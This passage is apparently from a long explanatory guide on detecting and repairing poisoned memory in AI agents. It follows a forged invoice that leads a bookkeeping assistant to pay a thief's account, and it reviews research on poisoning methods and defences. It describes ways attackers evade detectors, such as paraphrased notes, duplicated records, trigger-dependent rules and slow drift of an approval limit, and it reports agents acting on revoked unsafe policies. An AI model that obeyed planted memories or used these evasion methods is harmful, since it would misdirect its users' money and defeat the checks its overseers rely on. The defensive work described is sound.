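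SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to zero against the hospital and shopping agents and to 6% against the question-answering agent. It raised no false alarms on 326 genuine records. In the hospital tests, all of the protection came from the Reasoning Guard, since removing it brought the success rate back to 100%. However, the researchers took the stock phrases the Guard looks for from FARMA's templates. The Guard gave no significant protection against a version of the attack that paraphrased its notes to avoid the known patterns.

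Comparing the claimed number of runs with the store is a better test than looking for phrases, because it checks a claim against evidence. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) goes further and proposes verifying what the agent did, since a forgery can look ordinary and carry a valid signature. The joinery firm could search its payment software's log for any check of 8802.

The timing and origin of records may also reveal many forged notes added together. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave signs in the metadata of a batch of records, which content checks ignore. A dozen new notes about one supplier in an afternoon might justify a closer look, even if each one sounds natural.

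### Telling the assistant what not to save

Most of these checks run outside the main model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether instructions to the model itself could stop it saving false memories from documents. They tried simple instructions, instructions improved by an automated search, markers around outside text with a reminder not to save anything from it, and the simple instructions combined with the markers.

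The researchers then gave the attacker the defended prompt and searched for a new attack. Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of false memories about the assistant's behaviour that the model saved, first under the original attack and then under the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Optimised instructions | Markers | Simple instructions and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
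| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

The best defence depended on the model. Optimised instructions worked best for DeepSeek, while Kimi resisted the adapted attack only when the outside text had markers. A developer who tested only the original attack would have thought that optimised instructions protected Kimi fairly well. Simple instructions stopped every attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of the false memories. With either simple or optimised instructions, the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to. These results cover assistants that save memories through a tool,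 not those with a separate memory manager.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a separate model that scans each document and tries to remove any hostile passage before the assistant reads it. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 on locating such passages. But an invoice that only states a false account number may have no hostile passage for a scanner to find.

### How many alarms are real

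Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if false records are rare. Suppose a store has 10,000 records, of which ten are false. A detector catches 95% of the false records and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

The detector raises about 209 alarms, and only about 4.5% of them are real. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand untampered records.

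Few studies test enough harmless records to establish such a low rate. SENTINEL's result of no false alarms in 326 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, which would mean around 90 false alarms in this store.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector had the same error rates but erred independently, about 13 of the 209 flagged records would still be flagged after it examined them, nine of them false memories. Two filters that examine wording would probably make many of the same mistakes. A test of what the record makes the assistant do is more likely to be independent of a wording filter.

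### Running a task with and without a record

The firm can run the same request with and without the suspect record in a test environment where no money moves. If the assistant prepares a payment to 8802 only when the record is present, the record is the cause. The firm should run both versions several times, because a model's responses to the same request can vary.

*DriftGuard* (2026) applies this idea while an agent is in use. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieved one memory that looked suspicious but did no harm, and another that looked normal but directed the agent to an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second memory changed the harmful outcome. This test takes one extra run for each memory retrieved.

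Such a test can show that a record influences a payment but not that the record is false, because removing Harlow's true account would change the payment too. The firm still needs outside evidence, such as a phone call to Harlow.

Removing one record at a time can also clear the guilty ones. Gao and colleagues define the influence of record i as Δᵢ, the difference between the response with all the retrieved memories and the response without that record. If Δᵢⱼ is the difference when the tester removes records i and j together, their interaction is

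Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

A difference of 1 means that the payment goes to a different account, and 0 means that it doesn't. Suppose one false record states that Harlow has a second account for oak, and another gives that account's ending as 8802. Removing either record or both restores the correct payment, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Suppose instead that the thief plants two copies of a record that gives the false account. Removing one copy changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both restores the correct payment, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who removed only one record at a time would conclude that both copies were harmless. FARMA's repeated notes could have the same effect.

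Testing memories in pairs would reveal the two copies, but 20 memories form 190 pairs, and an attacker could defeat the test by planting three copies. In Gao and colleagues' tests, removing the poisoned records made 89–96% of corrupted responses clean again. However, the researchers already knew which records to remove, and an investigator usually doesn't.

A test can miss a triggered record if it doesn't include the trigger. The false rule about payments in the last week of March, for example, would not affect a test in June. Gao and colleagues measured each such record's influence in an ordinary situation and in its triggering situation, and confirmed that its influence was greater when the trigger was present. But the firm would have to guess which situations to test, perhaps starting with large payments, new suppliers and the end of the financial year.

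### Planting test records

The firm could also add records whose correct effect it already knows. It might invent a supplier and an account, then ask the assistant each week to prepare a test payment to that supplier. If the assistant used another account or didn't ask for approval for a payment above £2,000, something would be wrong with the store, the search or the rules. The test could reveal a false rule that affects all suppliers, but it would miss a change to Harlow's account alone. An attacker who can read the store might also recognise the invented supplier and leave its record untouched.

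*MemPot* plants trap records in an agent's memory to catch people who are trying to extract its contents. The records are designed to turn up often in an attacker's searches without being conspicuous to ordinary users. The system gathers evidence over a series of queries before deciding whether someone is attacking. Because *MemPot* detects theft, it would help against tampering only if the attacker explored the memory before changing it.

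A firm can also test the writing stage by sending its assistant a fake invoice from the invented supplier and checking what the assistant saves. The firm should then remove the results so that they don't affect real work.

### Following a whole sequence of actions

Researchers at the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated multistep attacks on agents with memory. One of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Backdoor triggers and slow drift in particular could evade tests that examined one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions.

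Slow drift works because each change is small. Suppose an attacker gets the assistant to raise the firm's £2,000 approval limit by 5% at a time. A check that compares each new limit with the previous one might accept every change. After nine changes, the limit is

£2,000 × 1.05⁹ ≈ £3,103

The assistant can now pay Harlow's £3,100 invoice without asking the owner. Comparing the current limit with the original would have shown a 55% rise. A single-step test is even less likely to detect tampering that depends on a trigger, because the agent behaves normally until the trigger occurs.

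The Calgary attacks were simulated, so the number 2,614 doesn't indicate how common such attacks are. The study is useful because it shows when their effects appear. A test that ends when the assistant saves a record, or after one harmless answer, can miss the damage.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, follows a false memory through later sessions. It distinguishes persistence, in which the original false record remains and the agent retrieves it again, from propagation, in which the agent writes the falsehood into new records or rewrites accurate ones to include it. If the bookkeeping assistant pays 8802 and then notes that the payment went through, the falsehood has propagated to a new record, which a test that tracked only the original would miss.

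Software can also look for patterns in the agent's actions, such as reading a memory and then immediately sending money. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) found that such a detector needs memory retrieval to be visible. In one set-up, the agents had no retrieval tool and read their memory without any visible step. The detector flagged 240 of 360 sessions, including all 40 successful attacks and 200 false alarms. Its ranking of sessions was slightly worse than chance. An assistant that loads its memory automatically at the start of every session would cause the same problem.

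In another set-up, some agents recalled the false rule but refused to follow it. Their actions before refusing still looked like an attack, so these cases were hard for the detector to classify. An alarm in such a case still has some use because the false record remains in the store.

### Could the AI notice by itself?

An assistant that reads a forged note saying "I have already verified Harlow's new account" usually has no other record of the earlier session to check it against. A human bookkeeper might remember not having made the call, but the model has only the stored text.

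Asking the model whether it trusts a memory doesn't solve this. In the hospital-records study, Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as both the agent and its guard, and it gave perfect trust scores to 54 poisoned records. This was one experiment with an old model, and newer models may judge better. But even a more capable model can't tell whether 4417 or 8802 is correct by reading two equally plausible notes.

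Models process hostile documents differently from harmless ones. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models as they read documents. The best probes ranked a randomly chosen hostile document above a randomly chosen harmless one 93–99% of the time. Successful attacks also drew more of the model's attention than failed ones.

A company that runs a model could use such probes to raise an alarm before the assistant saves anything. The probes need access to the model's internal activity, which customers who use it only through a website or programming interface normally don't have. Probes trained on one model worked no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, which raised the scores to 0.74–0.85. These experiments tested the probes while a model read a hostile document. By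 the time the assistant retrieves the false memory, that document is gone and only a short, ordinary sentence may remain.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested more directly whether a model can recognise words that aren't its own. He inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as intended when he also planted a representation of it in the model's earlier internal activity. This suggests that the model was partly comparing the word with traces of its own earlier processing, though Lindsey found such abilities unreliable.

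The software normally saves a memory's text and discards the internal activity that produced it, so a new session can't check the text against those traces. Even if the traces survived, they wouldn't expose a forged invoice that the assistant had honestly summarised, because the assistant did write that summary.

Developers can keep the original conversations and a log of tool calls where the assistant can read but not rewrite them. The assistant can then look up the session in which it supposedly verified Harlow's account. It might find no such check, or find that 8802 came from an emailed invoice. Either would give it a reason to stop the payment and ask the owner, who could then phone Harlow.

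## Finding out what was changed and restoring a good state

Harlow Timber's September invoice, for £3,100, fell due on 1 October, and the bookkeeping assistant paid it. On 12 October Harlow phones the joinery firm to ask where the money is. The owner finds that it went to an account ending in 8802. She should call her bank first, because a bank can sometimes recall a recent transfer. Then she needs to find out what happened to the assistant's memory and repair it.

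### The order of an investigation

Correcting record 5 right away would overwrite evidence. She should first stop the assistant from writing memories and stop any background process that merges or rewords them overnight. She can then copy the records, vector index, logs, saved agent states and incoming emails to a machine the attacker can't reach.

An investigator should copy whole database files, because deleted text often survives in them. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a separate history file. In one test, six planted secrets were still in that file after Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request. This is a privacy defect, but the file may hold the only copy of a record's earlier text.

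The next step is to compare the copy with a dated snapshot from before the trouble. Suppose the firm saves a snapshot every night and the owner picks the one from 2 September. She then looks in the log for the write that caused each difference.

| Difference since 2 September | Matching write in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New record 9: a summary of the week's post, giving Harlow's account as 8802 | Assistant, 4 September, from 21 emails | One of the emails may be forged |
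| Record 5 changed from 4417 to 8802 | Assistant, 11 September, from record 9 | Derived from the summary |
| Record 7 now puts fuel receipts under "travel" | Assistant, 15 September, at the owner's request | Genuine |
| New record 10: a routine for paying suppliers, with Harlow as its example | Assistant, 1 October, from the completed payment | Derived from record 5 |

Every difference between the store and the snapshot has a matching entry in the write log, so the attacker probably used the assistant's ordinary way of saving memories. A difference with no entry would suggest that someone had edited the database directly or tampered with the log, which is why the log needs the protections described earlier. If the store matched the snapshot exactly and the assistant had still paid 8802, the owner would suspect that someone had faked a record as the assistant read it, and would check the query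 logs.

A firm with snapshots but no log can still work out when a record changed. The owner checks the middle snapshot, then keeps halving the range that must contain the change. There are 40 nights between 2 September and 12 October, so she needs at most six comparisons to find the night when record 5 changed. This works only if the false value stayed in place once it appeared. If the product rewords its memories every night, she would also have to distinguish the false change from many harmless ones.

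To learn how the attacker got in, she reads the 21 emails behind record 9 and finds an invoice from an address that isn't Harlow's. She has to close this route before she restores anything, or the next forged invoice will do the same damage. If the attacker had used a flaw in the memory software, she would need to install the patch first.

She then follows the recorded derivation links forward from the invoice to record 9, record 5, the payment and record 10. Searching for "8802" is a useful cross-check, but it would miss a routine that mentions only "Harlow's new account".

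Finally, the owner checks which actions relied on the false records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' evidence, lists what a system should log at each retrieval: the query, the records returned, their ranking scores, the context in which the agent reused them, and what used them next. With such a log, she could list every task for which the assistant retrieved record 5 after 11 September. Retrieval alone doesn't prove that the record affected the result, but the list shows which tasks to check. Her bank statement independently shows any other transfers to 8802.

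### What nobody can establish without logs or snapshots

If the firm kept neither, the store contains 8802 and no trace of 4417. The owner can't tell from it when record 5 changed or what changed it. Deletions are worse, because a list of seven records doesn't show that there used to be an eighth.

Snapshots alone would give an investigator the old and new values but not who made the change. A log might give her the writer and the time, but if it kept only hashes, she could check a guess at the old wording but couldn't recover it from the log. Without retrieval logs, she couldn't list the answers and decisions that the false record had influenced.

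Evidence from outside the memory can fill some gaps. Harlow's older invoices show the right account, and the bank has a record of every payment. There may be no such evidence for a user's preference or a routine that the assistant worked out for itself.

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends an append-only history of memory versions so that investigators can replay events. It also warns that if monitoring doesn't trigger alerts, a team will discover poisoning only during a post-incident review.

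### What survives when someone deletes the false record

Deleting record 5 leaves records 9 and 10, and the assistant could use either one to write the false account back into its list of suppliers. Lin and colleagues note that information derived from one memory can end up in conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes, learned lessons, shared stores and audit records.

Ameur and colleagues tested how often deleted information can still be recovered. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had the model Qwen2.5 7B write memories from those conversations. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into the memories. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone holding all the files could still recover information about 70 of the secrets. When each record had its own encryption key and the researchers destroyed only the keys of the original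 messages, that person could still recover information about 67.

Copies may also have reached other agents. If the joinery firm's assistant had sent its supplier list to an agent that orders timber, cleaning the assistant's store wouldn't correct the ordering agent's copy. AWS describes an alarm that quarantines affected entries across downstream agents when a model has made up a fact. The same mechanism could help with planted facts.

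Learned procedures are harder to trace because a later procedure can inherit a fault from an earlier one without repeating any of its wording. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that wrote short instructions, called skills, based on its completed tasks and read them in later tasks. On 50 command-line tasks, its success rate rose to 62% after three rounds, when it had 105 skills, then fell to 50% after five, when it had 179.

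The researchers tried to undo this loss of 12.3 percentage points:

- Removing the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 points.
- Removing those skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points.
- The other 5.6 points stayed lost.

In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had led to two more skills, on merging and rebasing. When the researchers removed only the original, the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

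No attacker planted these defective skills, though a planted skill could spread the same way. The exact sizes are uncertain. The agent tried each task three times, so 1.7 points is only two or three runs out of 150, and the 95% confidence intervals were about 30 points wide. Removing the descendants also required a record of which skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one. The researchers say existing skill libraries don't keep this record.

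Shang and colleagues conclude that no later cleanup can restore the earlier performance, and that agents should test skills before using them. Their own system did this and reached 72% with only 37 skills. They didn't report trying the simplest repair, reloading the 105 skills from round three. That set had scored 62%, so restoring a saved copy might have recovered most of the loss.

### Marking a record as no longer valid

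Some memory systems keep an outdated record and mark it as revoked, which preserves the history for an investigator. This repairs the memory only if the software stops giving the record to the agent. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested whether Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee withhold revoked records from the agent.

The researchers loaded each system with a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. They then asked an ordinary question, gave the search results to an agent, and recorded whether it chose the unsafe action. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

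No system enforced revocation in every case. They failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded the revocation.** This happened with cognee, LangMem and Mem0 when the new policy arrived as ordinary text.
- **The system hid the mark.** Zep recorded some revocations but didn't show them to the application, which therefore couldn't filter out the old policy.
- **The system ignored its own mark.** Graphiti returned revoked records by default, and Mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its normal filter.

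The two set-ups that ignored the mark ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because the text didn't show which policy was old. A filter on the agent's chosen action reduced it to 18.1%. When the store withheld revoked records, no agent took the unsafe action.

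The ranking may have been less extreme for two bank accounts. Shen and colleagues suggest that search favoured the revoked policies because they tended to use more absolute language, whereas two notes about Harlow's account could differ only in their digits. Even so, the owner should run a search to check whether the assistant can still retrieve 8802 after it has been marked as invalid.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It withholds records marked as revoked, and if two records conflict, it withholds the older one. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. With one store that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the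 conflict. With Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

### Restoring a whole snapshot

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's entire memory after every write. To restore an earlier version, the software loads that snapshot, uses it for all later reads and discards the versions saved after it.

The owner can make this repair without knowing what the assistant derived from the forged invoice. If she restores the snapshot from 2 September, records 9 and 10 disappear and record 5 has 4417 again. But she also loses her change to the rule for fuel receipts and every other genuine memory from the past 40 days. She has to choose the date carefully, since a snapshot from May would bring back Harlow's old account, 2093. ChronoMem discards the later versions, so she needs to copy the evidence before she restores the snapshot.

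Users can also ask ChronoMem in plain language to undo a change, but it often chooses the wrong version. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, it chose the right version for 20.5% of requests. For a second benchmark, the paper gives 33.4% in a table and 39.4% in the text. An investigator who knows the version number can enter it directly instead.

Restoring the memory worked far better than telling the model to act as if it had been restored. With Llama 3.1 8B, answers about the earlier state scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct answer after a restore, but 2.3% when the model received only the instruction.

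### Removing the bad records and recomputing the rest

The owner could instead delete records 9 and 10, put 4417 back in record 5, and have the assistant summarise the week's post again without the forged invoice. This keeps her fuel rule. Lin and colleagues describe a system that automates this kind of repair by following the links from a faulty memory to the records and actions that depended on it. The system keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest, though some faults still came back later.

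Munirathinam tested seven ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 poisoned entries. The score combines the share of poison removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U) and how well the poison stays away afterwards (R):

score = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero. The best method removed every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64, but it can't work if the source labels are wrong. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because they were designed to find content such as leaked passwords and known attack patterns, not plausible lies. Munirathinam created both the benchmark and the tool that scored best on it.

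Every automatic method that tried to preserve useful memories failed when the poison was inside a genuine record from a trusted source. If the attacker had added 8802 to record 4, deleting that record would also have erased the fact that Harlow supplies the firm's oak. Munirathinam's tool sets such records aside for a person to review.

### Making every descendant unreadable

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues designed, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from. For an original message s, the key is

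k(s) = F(S, s)

where S is the system's secret state and F is a function that produces keys. For a memory d derived from parents p₁ to pₘ, it is

k(d) = H(k(p₁) ‖ … ‖ k(pₘ) ‖ F(S, d))

where H combines its inputs into a new key. To delete s, the system changes S so that nobody can compute F(S, s) again. Every descendant of s then becomes unreadable, including encrypted copies in old backups, and the system doesn't have to find them. In the test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker who held all the files and current keys recovered none.

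As described earlier, LinEra treats everything the model could see as a parent, so a deletion spreads further when each summary covers more text. A simple formula explains how much further. If someone deletes a random share p of the conversation turns, a memory that depends on f turns survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When the model wrote memories from four turns at a time, each memory depended on an average of 3.8 turns. Deleting 1% of turns should therefore erase about 3.7% of the memories (1 − 0.99^3.8), close to the 3.8% the researchers measured.

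When the model summarised whole sessions, it also read earlier summaries, which had their own sources. Each memory then depended on 181.5 turns on average, so at least one of them was likely to be among the deleted 1%. Putting that average into the formula gives a predicted loss of 84%, but the number of sources varied widely. Applying the formula across the actual range gives 77.2%, close to the measured 73.0%.

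Deleting 1% of turns also cut the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows. Recomputing the lost memories from the surviving turns restored both scores. The smaller windows gave better answers even before the deletion, so choosing them might have no downside.

LinEra protects confidentiality, but the firm needs to correct its assistant's memory. LinEra can stop the assistant from reading anything derived from the forged invoice, but it won't restore 4417. If the attacker sent a second email with the same number as the forged invoice, memories derived only from that email would survive. LinEra's deletion could also make the investigator's copy of the store unreadable, unless she had already saved a decrypted version.

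| | Whole snapshot | Selective removal and recomputation | Cryptographic deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm needs beforehand | A snapshot from before the attack | Complete records of derivation | Complete records of derivation, and encryption from the start |
| Genuine later memories | Lost | Mostly kept | Lost if the model saw the deleted source when writing them |
| Harlow's correct account | Restored, if the snapshot is recent enough | Restored, if someone can find the old value | Not restored |
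| Copies already sent elsewhere | Remain | Remain | Remain if readable without LinEra's keys |

With only three affected records, the owner would probably do best to remove only those and take the correct account from the September snapshot. If she found hundreds of altered records, or couldn't reliably tell which records were derived from others, restoring the whole snapshot would be safer.

### Five requirements for a recoverable memory

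In the November 2026 revision of their survey, Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for a memory system that people can audit and repair:

- **Write authorisation.** Every record comes from an authenticated source, and the rules at the time allowed that source to write it.
- **Provenance visibility.** An authorised auditor can trace every record back to the original writes, through any summaries or merges.
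- **Principal-scoped retrieval.** A search returns only records that the person or agent asking is currently allowed to see.
- **Rollbackability.** The system keeps recovery points and can restore them under today's deletion and access rules.
- **Verified forgetting.** After a deletion, the chance that a defined set of test queries exposes the deleted content stays below a limit fixed in advance.

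The rollback condition requires the restored memory to match the memory at the chosen time, except that every later deletion and change of access still applies. If the owner deletes a note about a clerk's illness on 20 September and then restores the snapshot from 2 September, the note must stay deleted. ChronoMem's published procedure has no step to ensure this. The rollback must also leave the log of past events intact, or the investigator would lose the history of the attack.

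### Checking the repair and the payments

An assistant's report that it has deleted a false memory isn't proof that the memory is gone. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes memory repair, compares the contents of memory before and after and gives no credit for delete commands or the agent's own claims. To pass, the agent must have removed the malicious content and kept the substance of every harmless memory that the test requires. The owner can make the same comparison using her preserved copy, then ask for a test payment to Harlow. She should repeat the test over the following weeks in case a surviving summary brings the false account back.

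Repairing the assistant's memory does not undo payments it has already made. Su and colleagues say that ChronoMem cannot reverse effects on the outside world, and Lin and colleagues say that such effects need separate handling. Restoring a snapshot can also cause new mistakes, because the assistant may lose its record of paying other suppliers in September and pay them again. The owner should compare its list of unpaid bills with her bank statement before she lets it make any more payments. She should also mark Harlow's invoice as unpaid, since the firm still owes Harlow £3,100 whether or not the bank recovers the money.
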